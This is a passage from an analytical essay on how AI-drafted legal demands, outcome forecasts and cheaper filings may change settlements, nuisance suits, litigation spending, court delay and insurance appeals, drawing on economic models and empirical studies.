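The best evidence that forecasts help people settle comes from *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018), in which researchers supplied forecasts in the Mexico City Labor Court. The court mostly hears workers who say their employers dismissed them without the severance pay required by law. In the first group of cases, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average and the firms' lawyers put the firms' chance at 68%, which adds up to 147%.

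The researchers trained statistical models on thousands of finished cases and gave randomly chosen litigants a printed forecast for their own case. About 11% of ongoing cases settled on the day of the hearing when litigants received a forecast, compared with 6% when they didn't. A second round, at the first hearing of each case, produced a similar increase of about four points, but the increase was just short of statistical significance.

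The forecasts increased settlements only when the worker was present, which was less than a fifth of the time. When only the worker's lawyer attended, settlements did not increase, either at the time or over the next three and a half years. Sadka and colleagues infer that the lawyers did not pass the information on. This is encouraging for the optimists, because a worker who can ask an AI system directly doesn't depend on a lawyer for an honest estimate. In a later phase, the researchers gave forecasts to dismissed workers before they had hired a lawyer, and the rate of settlement before filing rose by about six percentage points, from 39%.

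The forecasts came from researchers working with the court, so neither side had reason to suspect the other of choosing the numbers. They also reflected actual court outcomes. Only 24% of workers whose cases went to judgment collected any money, and workers overall received about half of the legal minimum. A settlement close to what a claim would bring in court can therefore be far less than the worker is legally owed.

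### Facts that a forecast cannot settle

Forecasts of case outcomes from court documents are still limited. According to *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), forecasts of a win, a loss or a settlement were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right at least 95% of the time, but they covered only about 5% of documents.

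Two people can easily settle an uncertain claim if they agree on the odds, such as a 40% chance of winning. But each side may give its AI different facts. Suppose a landlord keeps a $1,000 deposit over a stained carpet. The tenant tells a chatbot that the stain was there when she moved in, and it puts her chances at 80%. The landlord tells his chatbot that the carpet was new, and it puts her chances at 20%. Both forecasts may be reasonable given what each person typed. But they value the claim $600 apart, so the two sides will settle only if going to court would cost them at least $600 combined.

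A dated photograph would help people with valid claims more than a better AI model would. Gans acknowledges that his economic model leaves out private information of this kind. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 1989 model by Joel Sobel in which a defendant must reveal what it knows if its offer is refused. In that model, the requirement always makes a trial less likely, and it leaves the claimant better off and the defendant worse off. But a claimant usually has to file a lawsuit before a court will order the other side to hand over its records.

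### Who can move the range

Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, takes the argument about prediction furthest. He thinks AI could make it much harder for negotiators to lie about their alternatives to a deal. Once both sides can see the range of possible agreements, they should quickly settle in the middle instead of haggling, because an equal split is the obvious choice.

He doesn't expect the agreements to be fair, though, because large companies will shift the settlement range in their favor before the two sides split it. They can spread the cost of specialized tools over thousands of negotiations and train them on their own records. They can also improve their own alternatives to settling and worsen the other side's. Suppose a firm uses AI to cut its cost of defending to $200, while the procedures in its contracts keep the claimant's cost of suing at $1,500. The strong claim then has a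 range of $2,500 to $4,200. Even if both sides know this range and split it equally, the claimant gets $3,350, which is $650 less than the expected judgment.

Eidenmüller's main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. Suppliers chose from scripted options, such as giving a discount in return for more notice before Walmart could end the contract. The chatbot reached agreements with 64% of the suppliers who took part and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%. That is a small gain for such a powerful buyer, and the negotiations were part of continuing business relationships rather than legal disputes. General-purpose AI models have improved greatly since he wrote, so a firm's lasting advantage may come less from better software than from its data and its power to write the contract.

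Courts could also shift the range. Arbel warns that judges who face more cases tend to make claims harder to bring or to win, as when the Supreme Court raised the standard for complaints in 2007 and 2009, which led to more dismissals of self-represented plaintiffs' cases. He fears that people who reach court will find their rights have shrunk. In the model, this lowers p. If stricter rules cut the strong claim's chance of winning from 40% to 20%, its expected judgment would fall to $2,000. That would halve the gain, but the claimant would still be better off than when suing cost $5,000 and the claim brought nothing.

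### What the view predicts

If cheap demands help people with valid claims settle, recipients should pay a larger share of small, well-documented demands before anyone files a lawsuit. Settlements of similar claims should also become more alike and move closer to the expected judgment, whether or not the claimant has a lawyer. If recipients instead stop believing threats that cost almost nothing to send, they should pay fewer demands before a lawsuit.

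The number of trials is a poor test of this view, because cheaper litigation should increase it and better forecasts of outcomes should reduce it. The amounts paid on weak claims are a better test. They should fall where the recipient of a demand can also defend itself cheaply, as an insurer with good records probably can. A small landlord who still needs a $3,000 lawyer would have to keep paying more than those claims are worth.

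## The view that cheap demands pay by exploiting people who cannot answer

People who hold the third view worry about recipients such as a small landlord who still needs a $3,000 lawyer. When suing costs $200 and defending costs $3,000, every credible claim in the $10,000 dispute settles for its expected judgment plus $1,400, which is half the difference between the two sides' costs. The extra $1,400 is 35% of the expected judgment for the claim with a 40% chance of winning and 280% for the weak claim, which has a 5% chance. A claim with a 3% chance would still settle for $1,700.

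A lower cost of pursuing a claim (Cp) gives a credible threat to a tenant with a good case, but also to someone with almost no case. Claimants can extract extra money because the recipient's cost of defending (Cd) is higher than Cp, and that extra disappears if Cd also falls to $200. The gap is widest for recipients who have no lawyer, no records and no idea whether the claim is any good.

### A lawsuit that nobody means to finish

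A weak claim may succeed even without a credible threat to go to trial. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) reviews the explanations for this. The one closest to the landlord's position rests on the procedural rule that a defendant who ignores a lawsuit normally loses by default, whatever the merits.

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) gives an example in which a claimant pays $25 to file a claim and another $100 to go on to trial, while the recipient pays $200 to defend. The claimant has a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Because the expected judgment is $10, the claimant would never go to trial, and the recipient knows it.

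Suppose the claimant files anyway and demands $180. Ignoring the suit would cost the recipient $1,000. Defending would make the claimant drop the case but would cost $200, so the recipient pays the $180. Any demand up to $200 would succeed.

A good claim gets no more if it is too small to take to trial. A claimant with a 70% chance of winning $300 and a trial cost of $250 would also give up if the recipient put up a defense, and can also get up to $200. The strength of the claim matters only when a trial would be worthwhile for the claimant. With a 70% chance of winning $1,000, the claimant could get up to $900.

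On this reasoning, both claims in the $10,000 dispute could settle for up to $3,000, even if a trial would cost the claimant $5,000. The claimant only needs to be able to file for less than $3,000. In general, the most a recipient would pay to settle is the cost of defending or the full judgment, whichever is lower. A recipient who cannot raise $3,000 for a lawyer is in an even worse position, because the alternative to settling is a default judgment for $10,000. Such a person might agree to pay more than $3,000 in installments.

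Rosenberg and Shavell add that a skilled drafter can usually write a complaint that survives an early motion to dismiss, after which the recipient has to gather evidence. AI supplies some of that skill cheaply, but apparently not reliably, judging by Cohen-Sasson's dismissal rates.

The model applies much better to lawsuits than to letters, because nobody loses by default for ignoring a letter. But a person used to throwing away empty threats may also throw away a real summons.

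### Paying for a lawsuit in stages

A claimant can also spend money on a lawsuit gradually and stop at any point. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk 1996) showed that this can make a threat credible even when pJ is less than Cp. In its example, which Grundfest and Huang (2006) retell, the expected judgment is 100 and each side would spend 140 to reach it in two stages of 70. A claimant who went to judgment would lose 40 on average.

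The reasoning starts at the halfway point and works backward. By then the claimant has already spent the first 70 and can spend another 70 to get 100, so the threat to continue is credible. The claimant would accept anything above 30 and the recipient would pay anything below 170. If they split the difference, they settle at 100. At the outset, then, the claimant can expect to spend 70 and get a settlement of 100, so the threat to start is credible too. The two sides settle for 100 before either has spent anything.

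With two equal stages, the threshold for the weak claim in the $10,000 dispute is a Cp below $1,000, rather than below $500 for a single payment. Suppose AI cuts the cost of suing to $900, while defending still costs $3,000. Taking the weak claim to judgment would lose the claimant $400 on average, yet the claim would settle for $1,550. Stages help the strong claim even more, because it would settle for $3,000 at the old cost of $5,000, without AI.

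Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, argue that Bebchuk's result depends on an unrealistic model of bargaining, in which one side, chosen at random, makes a final offer. In practice, the recipient can always make a counteroffer. At the halfway point it can offer 31, slightly more than the claimant would get by continuing, and repeat that offer whenever the claimant asks for more. The claimant has no better alternative, so it accepts. But nobody would spend 70 to get 31, so the original threat is not credible.

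They find that the same tactic works better for defendants. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and the recipient has a defense that would cost each side 140 and cut the claim's value to 100. The recipient wouldn't spend 140 to save 100, but once it has spent the first 70, it would spend the second. The claimant would then have 30 left after paying its own second 70, which is less than the first 70 it had to spend to get there. A claimant who foresees this gives up at the start. If they are right, splitting costs into stages helps someone with a weak claim less than it helps an insurer that can file one cheap motion after another against a person with a valid claim.

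The prospect of new information can also stop the claimant's threat from being credible. Grundfest and Huang suppose that a ruling at the halfway point will move Bebchuk's expected judgment of 100 to either 130 or 70, with equal chances. The claimant would drop the case after the bad ruling, so spending the first 70 on the case buys only an even chance of 130, which is worth 65. If the ruling could instead move the expected judgment to 200 or zero, the claim would settle for 100 again.

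### The arithmetic of mass demands

Someone who sends thousands of demands doesn't need any particular one to be credible. If a $300 demand costs $50 to send, the sender breaks even when one recipient in six pays. If it costs 10 cents to send, one in 3,000 is enough.

The patent company MPHJ wrote to small businesses about their scanners, and its campaign gives a real response rate. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014), which the agency drafted before the two sides settled, reports that MPHJ sold 17 licenses, or about one for every 970 businesses that received a letter. At that rate, a $300 demand would bring in 31 cents per letter. A sender who spent $50 on each letter would lose nearly all of that $50, while one who spent 10 cents would make 21 cents, or about $210,000 on a million letters. The response to a small demand might well be higher,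 since MPHJ was asking for at least $20,000. But 10 cents covers only the message, and the sender also has to find addresses, handle replies and collect the money.

The FTC alleged that MPHJ sent letters only to businesses with fewer than 100 employees and used 81 company names. MPHJ's law firm charged no hourly fees and took 30% or 40% of what recipients paid. So even in 2012, a client could send thousands of letters on a law firm's letterhead without paying for them in advance, and the letterhead was poor evidence that anyone would sue.

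If each of the 17 buyers had 20 employees and paid $1,000 for each, MPHJ took in $340,000. Recipients who refused to pay also had costs, and the digital-rights group EFF stressed the strain and expense for thousands of small businesses. If only one in ten of them had paid for an hour of a lawyer's time at the average rate of $292, their combined bill would have been about $480,000, more than MPHJ took in.

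In *A Theory of Pre-litigation Settlement and Patent Assertion Entities* (2018), Leshui He explains when free demands can do better than this. In his model, the claimant knows how much a claim is worth and the recipient doesn't. Claimants whose claims are worth less than a certain amount all make the same demand and receive the same payment, including those who would never sue. Claimants with more valuable claims sue, because they can get more once the recipient has learned the claim's true value. The model requires recipients to believe that a good share of the claims are large and that the senders could afford to sue over them, which MPHJ's recipients evidently didn't believe.

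### Patent firms that sued first

Patent assertion entities buy patents in order to demand money from companies that may be infringing them. The FTC (2016) used its legal powers to obtain confidential records from 22 of these firms and their affiliates for 2009 to 2014. It found no case in which the firms made money from cheap licenses by sending demands without suing, although critics often describe them as businesses that depend on demand letters for their income.

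Most of the firms sued first and settled soon afterward, with lawsuits preceding 93% of the licenses they sold and two-thirds of their cases settling within a year. About 77% of the licenses brought in less than $300,000, roughly the lowest estimate of the cost of defending a patent case through the exchange of evidence. The FTC concluded that settlements this small were consistent with nuisance litigation. These firms filed 96% of the lawsuits in the study but earned only 20% of the revenue, about $800 million. A few firms with very large patent portfolios earned the rest, often without suing.

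The pattern fits Rosenberg and Shavell's model closely, because a lawsuit, unlike a letter, forces the recipient to spend money. But the Heritage Foundation's *The FTC's PAE Study Recommendations* objects that the $300,000 benchmark comes from a single survey of legal costs. A low price also doesn't prove a claim was weak, because a valid patent on a minor feature would be cheap to license too.

The FTC's findings suggest that AI matters more for making lawsuits cheaper than for making letters cheaper. Patent firms could afford to sue because each defendant would pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid the cost of defending the case. If AI can draft the complaint, suing may also be profitable for claims of a few thousand dollars.

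### Demands in 2025 and 2026

Some senders already combine a cheap demand with a lawsuit that is ready to file. According to ZwillGen, the Californian who sends demands under the state's privacy law says he finds his claims by visiting a company's website, running a search, and using the browser's built-in tools to see whether Google, Meta or another outside firm receives the search terms. His more recent demands come with a drafted complaint. MPHJ also attached complaints to its letters, but the Californian has a record of filing his.

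Website accessibility lawsuits are an unusually clear example of claims whose settlement value is mostly legal costs. Serial plaintiffs have filed thousands of lawsuits, mainly against small businesses, alleging that websites are inaccessible to disabled people, according to Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026). Brann & Isaacson's *Small Businesses Caught in Surge of ADA Website Lawsuits* (2026) notes that plaintiffs can't recover damages under the federal statute, although those who win may recover their lawyers' fees. A business that settles is therefore paying to avoid its own legal fees and those it might owe the plaintiff. Many of the websites probably are inaccessible, so the claims aren't necessarily false. Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Pro Se ADA Title III And FHA Lawsuit Numbers Surge* (2025) names AI as the likely cause of a rise in disability and housing suits by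 people without lawyers.

People can make large demands without AI. Levy (2026), in *Is public ranting at Daniel DeSouza a sensible response*, discusses a law firm's letter asking a video blogger for $282,500 over 14 celebrity photographs, or about $20,000 per picture. Levy, who has often criticized the firm's demands, calls the episode "a tale of excess." Nothing in his account suggests that AI wrote the letter, but AI would make letters like it cheaper to send. The same is true of invented claims, such as those in false copyright takedown notices.

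The evidence from employment cases points the other way. According to Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation*, in federal cases with self-represented workers that ended between 2023 and 2025, employers won more than 40 times as often as workers. Only 29% of these cases settled, compared with 77% when the worker had a lawyer. Under Rosenberg and Shavell's model, nearly every case with a self-represented worker would have settled for some amount. Employers evidently preferred to pay for a defense, even though the law firm reports that AI is keeping weak cases alive longer. Unlike a person who faces one lawsuit in a lifetime, employers have lawyers, insurance and a reason to worry about future claims.

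### What recipients can do

The most direct remedy is to cut the cost of answering. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, a claim that nobody would take to trial can't bring in more than the recipient's cost of defense (Cd), so if AI lowers Cd below the filing fee, suing for nuisance value stops paying. A recipient with many similar claims can lower its cost that far without AI. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine 1,000 suits that share $20,000 of factual research and need $50 of separate work each, for a total of $70 per suit. A family restaurant with one demand has nobody to share the research with, unless a trade association organizes it. He's model also predicts that cheaper defense will reduce payments before a lawsuit but increase the number of lawsuits, because serious claimants can no longer get as much with a letter.

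A recipient can also build a reputation for never paying. Fighting the weak claim to judgment costs $3,500 on average, including the chance of losing, while paying it costs $1,900. If fighting one claim deters all later ones, it is cheaper than paying whenever the recipient would otherwise face at least two. This doesn't help a person who expects only one claim, and it can hurt people with valid claims. In the model in *Financially-Constrained Lawyers* (Landeo and Nikitin, 2016), cheaper litigation leads to more small claims, recipients respond by lowering their offers, and more cases go to trial. The only victims who gain in the model are those with small losses who previously couldn't sue.

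Making the loser pay both sides' costs does more to separate the claims.

| What the claimant expects from suing | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs; suing $200, defending $3,000 | $3,800 | $300 |
| Loser pays; suing $200, defending $3,000 | $2,080 | −$2,540 |
| Loser pays; suing $200, defending $200 | $3,760 | $120 |

In the middle row, only the strong claim is credible. In the last row, the weak claim is credible again because the loser would have almost no costs to pay. Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, point out more generally that people may bring frivolous suits when legal costs are small compared with the amount at stake. The harm would be modest here, since the weak claim would settle for about $320.

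The rule fails if the claimant has no money to pay the recipient's costs, or if the recipient never responds. He also finds that fee-shifting reduces lawsuits but can lead more disputes to settle before a suit, where weak claims settle for as much as stronger ones. Rosenberg and Shavell declined to treat their model as grounds for recommending the rule. The model also predicts more lawsuits by people with very strong claims.

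They later proposed letting a defendant ask the court not to enforce any settlement, so that a claimant who only wanted a settlement would have no reason to sue. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, replies that this would also block good claims. The claimant with a 70% chance of winning $300 needs a settlement as much as a fraudulent one does.

Sanctions so far have been small and aimed at a different problem. In March 2026, a federal judge in Illinois imposed a $1,500 penalty for citations to cases that didn't exist, Baker Donelson reports. A weak claim with accurate citations would not have drawn that penalty. If one weak claim in ten drew a $1,500 penalty, the average cost would be $150 per claim, compared with a settlement of $1,900. Penalties for each letter work better against mass senders. At the $16,000 maximum that applied when MPHJ settled in 2014, the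 FTC could have cancelled out a profit of 21 cents per letter by penalizing one letter in 76,000, but only if the sender was already under an FTC order.

### What the view predicts

If cheap demands make money mainly by exploiting people, the money should come from recipients who don't contest them, whether or not the claims are valid. Some will pay after the first letter, and others will lose by default, as many debtors do when collectors sue. Payments should cluster just below the cost of responding and vary little with the strength of the claim. Senders would likely prefer recipients without lawyers and drop most claims once the recipient answers.

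The best test would be to give randomly chosen recipients free help responding. If most of the demands were valid, these recipients would still pay a good share of them, in amounts closer to the expected judgment. If senders were profiting mainly from people who couldn't answer, they would lose most of their income from the recipients who got help.

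## The view that both sides will do more work and the courts will slow down

A small landlord who gets free help can answer a weak claim, but the claimant can use AI to reply, and the fourth view concerns what happens when both sides keep going. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) separate what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as a good settlement. AI makes motions cheaper, but a motion helps mainly if it is better than the other side's. When both sides improve, each has to do more work to get the result it would have gotten before.

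Hourly billing adds to the problem because law firms earn more when they draft more. Curl and colleagues accept that extra work might help courts reach the right answer more often, but doubt that this would make up for the burden on judges.

### A contest over $10,000

Economists model this kind of rivalry as a contest. Suppose two sides are fighting over $10,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total work. If the claimant writes X pages and the recipient writes Y, the claimant's chance is X/(X + Y). In *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, Katz derives this formula for a case where the merits favor neither side and the judge picks the side with the stronger arguments.

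If each page costs c dollars to produce, the claimant expects to end up with

10,000 × X/(X + Y) − cX.

The claimant keeps writing until one more page would add only as much as it costs, which happens when

10,000 × Y/(X + Y)² = c.

The recipient's condition is the same, with X in the numerator instead of Y, so both sides write the same number of pages. Setting X equal to Y gives cX = 10,000/4, so each side spends $2,500 regardless of what a page costs.

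| | A page costs $100 | A page costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages each side writes | 25 | 250 |
| What each side spends | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Claimant's chance of winning | 50% | 50% |
| Pages the judge has to read | 50 | 500 |

Both sides would be better off if they kept writing 25 pages each and kept the savings. But at $10 a page, a claimant who wrote 50 pages instead would spend an extra $250 and raise the chance of winning from 50% to 67%, which is worth $1,667. The recipient has the same incentive to write more.

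AI doesn't change the settlement range in this model either. Both before and after the price of a page falls, the claimant expects to net $2,500 from a lawsuit and the recipient expects to lose $7,500. If they settle at the start for $5,000, nobody writes the 500 pages. The waste comes from disputes that settle late or not at all, and Katz notes that many cases settle only after the parties have spent heavily preparing for trial.

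If only the claimant has AI, the claimant's pages cost $10 each and the recipient's cost $100. The claimant then wins 91% of the time, and each side spends only $826. The claimant's expected gain rises from $2,500 to $8,264, so the recipient has a strong reason to buy the same software. Once it does, both sides' odds, spending and expected gains return to their original levels, but both produce more pages.

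Cheaper pages don't help a claimant with little money if they are also cheaper for the other side. A tenant who can spend only $250 against a landlord who can spend freely has a 16% chance of winning, whether a page costs each of them $100 or $10.

### Stronger and weaker claims

A common version of the formula weights each side's work by the merits of its case. On the strong claim, which has a 40% chance of winning when both sides do equal work, each side spends $2,400. On the weak claim, which has a 5% chance, each spends $475. Katz also concludes that parties spend more on close cases than on one-sided ones.

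After costs, the strong claim is worth $1,600 to the claimant and the weak claim only $25, so a $30 filing fee would make the weak claim not worth bringing. In the earlier examples, suing had a fixed cost, and AI could cut it enough to make a threat credible. In the contest, claimants choose how much to spend, and changing the price per page doesn't change what a lawsuit is worth to them.

It also matters which side gets the better tools first. In Katz's model, when the side likely to lose does more work, the favorite does more too, but when the favorite does more, the other side does less. So AI that helped only people with weak positions would make disputes longer, while AI that helped only the insurer in a case it was already winning would lead the policyholder to do less work.

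### When AI does save money

The savings remain if the court limits how much each side can submit. With a limit of 25 pages, both sides still fill it, but at $10 a page they spend $250 each instead of $2,500. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on managing AI-written submissions to institutions, notes that appellate briefs already have maximum lengths and that people whom a court has declared vexatious litigants may need a judge's permission to sue without a lawyer. It adds that a journal could cap the number of submissions, but that a court would find such a cap much harder to justify, because access to a court is a right.

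A page limit doesn't stop both sides from spending the savings on expert witnesses or collecting more evidence. Judges can also limit some of this spending. Curl and colleagues describe a federal rule that lets a judge appoint a neutral expert whom both parties pay, instead of hearing one hired by each side.

The contest also matters less when the facts largely decide the case. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, object that the usual formula lets unlimited effort win any case. They propose one in which the strength of each side's arguments limits how far effort can move the result. If the facts keep the claimant's chance between 45% and 55%, the two sides are fighting over only $1,000, and each spends $250. That spending still doesn't fall when pages get cheaper, but much less money is wasted. Most of the cost of such a case is work that somebody has to do once,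 such as finding the invoice and filling in the forms, and AI can reduce that cost.

More pages also don't always improve a party's chances. Cohen-Sasson found that the complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law but did not win more often. But extra pages can still help a party by making the other side spend money.

### What happened when documents went digital

Curl and colleagues' main historical example is discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. The side that holds the documents pays to search them, so a long request is cheap to write and expensive to answer. The side answering it can retaliate by handing over so much material that the useful documents are hard to find. Curl and colleagues cite one case in which a party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper, which was almost impossible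 to read and nauseated the opposing lawyers.

In the basic model, a request that costs the claimant $50 to write and the recipient $1,000 to answer raises the settlement by half the difference, or $475. If the recipient sends back a request with the same writing and answering costs, the settlement returns to the expected judgment, and each side faces an extra $1,050 in costs if they don't settle first.

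Lawyers can search digital files faster than boxes of paper, which could have made discovery much cheaper, but companies also began to keep far more files. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced over 1,000 pages in discovery for every page shown at trial.

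Both figures come from companies that complain about discovery or from their lawyers, and the rise in spending may partly reflect more lawsuits or higher hourly rates. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to say what digitization caused. Still, the example shows that savings can disappear. This could happen again because federal rules require discovery to be proportionate to the needs of the case, so judges may allow larger requests once each document costs less to review.

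### Waiting as a price

Both sides can use AI to write faster, but the judge still has to read what they write. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Overloaded judges can take longer, or they can delegate more to assistants and risk worse decisions.

Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and 1,500 new cases a year need a decision. The backlog grows by 500 cases a year, which adds six months to the wait each year. As the wait gets longer, more claimants settle, give up or never file. The wait stops growing when the number of new claimants willing to wait for a decision falls to 1,000 a year.

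The judge and economist Richard Posner and the law professor George Priest developed this idea. According to George and Guthrie's *Induced Litigation* (2004), Priest argued in 1989 that backlogs settle at a stable level of delay, so reforms speed up cases only temporarily. George and Guthrie expect adding judges to attract lawsuits, just as faster roads attract drivers. In the studies they review, a 1% increase in road capacity led to between 0.5% and 1% more driving in the long run.

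The limited evidence suggests this effect is only partial. *The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) tested the Posner–Priest hypothesis on a program to reduce court delay. The program shortened the time to both settlement and verdict, and the share of cases going to trial did not rise. Adding capacity can therefore reduce delay, at least for the few years that such data cover.

### Who can afford to wait

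Delay matters most to people who need money soon. Suppose the claimant with the strong claim, which has an expected judgment of $4,000, pays 25% a year on credit card debt. A dollar received in a year is worth 80 cents to this person today. The recipient, a firm, borrows at 5%. A lawsuit would cost each side $200 now, and the court adds no interest to the award.

| | Judgment after one year | Judgment after three years |
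|---|---|---|
| What the expected judgment is worth today to the claimant | $3,200 | $2,048 |
| What it costs the firm in today's money | $3,810 | $3,455 |
| Settlement range | $3,000 to $4,010 | $1,848 to $3,655 |
| Midpoint | $3,505 | $2,752 |

Adding two years to the wait for trial costs the claimant about $750, even if the case settles immediately. The settlement range also widens, which makes a deal easier to reach. Posner argued that delay makes settlement more likely, so a slow court may have a high settlement rate and low settlements.

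A long wait discourages some weak claims, but it filters claims by the claimant's patience rather than by merit. If a judgment takes five years and suing costs $200, a person paying 25% interest would not sue for a 70% chance of winning $600, because that chance is worth only $138 today. A claimant who can borrow at 5% would still sue for a 5% chance of winning $10,000, which is worth $392.

The best evidence on how delay affects settlements comes from *Justice Delayed is Justice Denied* (Honryo, Takahashi and Takahashi, 2021). When the housing market collapsed, foreclosure cases filled the courts in US states that require lenders to sue before taking a borrower's home. In Florida, one of those states, new real estate lawsuits rose from 4,300 in April 2007 to 39,000 in March 2010. Honryo and colleagues compared malpractice suits against doctors in Florida with similar cases in California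 and Michigan, where most foreclosures bypassed the courts.

As courts became busier, malpractice cases that ended in a payment settled sooner, and cases that patients dropped lasted longer. The first result is surprising because delay should encourage a doctor who was at fault to hold out. The study's explanation is that patients don't know whether the doctor was at fault and can give up at any time. When the wait is longer, patients keep going only if they have a better chance of an early payment, so in the model's equilibrium, doctors at fault pay earlier. Patients are also slower to give up, so doctors who did nothing wrong, and who never pay, must defend themselves for longer. Everyone except the doctors at fault ends up worse off.

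Because the model assumes a fixed payment, it can't show whether delay also leads to smaller settlements. The cases were also much larger than a dispute over a deposit, with an average settlement of about $319,000 in Florida. Even so, the cases are evidence against the prediction that congestion makes every dispute last longer.

### Insurance claims with AI on both sides

Both sides have gone furthest in automating disputes in insurance. Allstate's chief information officer has said that its claims emails were full of jargon and not very empathetic before the company used AI to write them. Hoffman concludes that the AI is better at turning people down. On the claimants' side, EvenUp has raised nearly $400 million, according to Burge and Smith. An insurer that responds by buying AI for the defense is acting like the recipient in the contest who buys the claimant's software.

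The same happens in smaller disputes. Hoffman found a website that sells tenants a $15 template for demanding a deposit back and sells landlords a $49.99 collection of AI prompts. He expects firms to raise prices to cover the cost of responding to AI-written complaints.

The best data come from health insurance, because the Affordable Care Act requires insurers to report denials and appeals. KFF, a health policy research group, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024 and that patients appealed fewer than 263,000 of them, or about three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials.

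Hoffman repeats a claim that most appeals in 2023 succeeded, but according to KFF's original analysis, as reported by MedCity News (2025), insurers upheld 56% of appealed denials that year. That share may not really have risen by ten points the following year, because Lo, Long and colleagues (2025) later had to update the figures in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* when the government corrected its data.

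Insurers also deny requests for prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get before giving a treatment. Employer Coverage's *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026) reports KFF's finding that marketplace insurers denied 18% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 43% of the denials that people appealed.

People probably appeal the denials that look most mistaken, so these rates don't mean that a third or more of all denials are wrong. But at a 34% success rate, a $40 AI-written appeal is worth buying for any denied claim above about $118. Many people don't know they can appeal to someone outside their insurer, and a chatbot can easily tell them. In KFF's research, according to MedCity News, only 40% of consumers thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

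If AI raised the share of denials that patients appeal from 0.3% to 3%, insurers would receive more than 2.5 million appeals a year. The 2024 figures show no sign of such an increase, although they predate the most capable models. The doctors who write deliberately long appeals are counting on someone at the insurer having to read them. Once the insurer uses AI to summarize the letters, the extra length adds almost no work. The length would matter again at the next stage, where an independent expert has to read the file.

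### Denials aimed at people who won't appeal

An insurer can save money by denying valid claims, even if it loses every appeal, as long as few patients appeal. Suppose 100 patients have valid claims for $1,000 each, and only 10 of them would appeal a denial. Paying everyone costs $100,000. Denying everyone and paying the 10 who appeal costs $10,000, plus the cost of handling the appeals. If AI leads 60 patients to appeal, denying everyone costs at least $60,000.

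An insurer that could predict who would appeal would pay those 60 immediately and deny the other 40. It would still pay $60,000 but receive no appeals. The law professor Jennifer Oliva fears this kind of targeting. She adds that AI could also pick out patients who are unlikely to live long enough to complete an appeal. Hoffman, who quotes her, names no insurer that does this. If one did, its low appeal rate would reflect the targeting rather than patients' satisfaction.

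### Longer files and later decisions

If this view is right, we would expect case files to get longer, while each dispute costs about the same and takes at least as long. We would also expect courts to slow down, and people who can't wait to settle for less than claimants with equally good cases who can. However, the foreclosure study suggests that defendants who know they are at fault may pay earlier.

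Spending on lawyers has not fallen so far. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that revenue at the largest US law firms grew by 13% in 2025, although the hours they billed hardly changed. Household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend even as more people represented themselves in federal court. Lawyers may still be producing more documents per hour, which billed hours don't measure. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, suggest instead that revenue rose because the clients who care most about price are moving work to cheaper firms, and those who stay with the largest firms are willing to pay more.

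Comparing courts would separate the two explanations. AI should make disputes cheaper in courts that enforce short page limits or use standard forms, because neither side can spend the savings on more pages. In courts where the parties can file as much as they like and demand each other's records, costs should stay high and files should grow.

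## The view that binding commitments matter more than cheap messages

Both sides in the contest over $10,000 would save money if each stopped at 25 pages, but neither can rely on the other to stop. A credible promise to stop would solve that problem, and a credible threat would change the settlement. People who hold the fifth view think such commitments matter far more than how many letters anyone sends. They expect a great deal to change if an agent is certain to sue when the recipient refuses, but little if a chatbot just writes a thousand threats.

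### The advantage of being unable to back down

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows it. The buyer says he won't go above $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. Because the buyer has given up his freedom to pay more, a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

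Threats can work the same way. One of Schelling's examples is a threat to sue expensively over small damages, which may succeed even though carrying it out would hurt the sender. The strong claim, with its 40% chance of winning $10,000, is such a case at the original costs of $5,000 to sue and $3,000 to defend. A lawsuit would cost the claimant $1,000 on average and the recipient $7,000. A recipient who knows the claimant will back down pays nothing, but one who knows the claimant can't back down would pay up to $7,000 to settle, so the claimant wouldn't have to sue.

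Schelling noticed that bargaining through an agent can help. The agent may have instructions that are hard to change, as when a board authorizes its buyer to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for months. An agent may also have its own reasons to carry out a threat. An insurance company's threat to sue after a car accident is more convincing than a driver's, because the company has to protect its reputation in later accidents.

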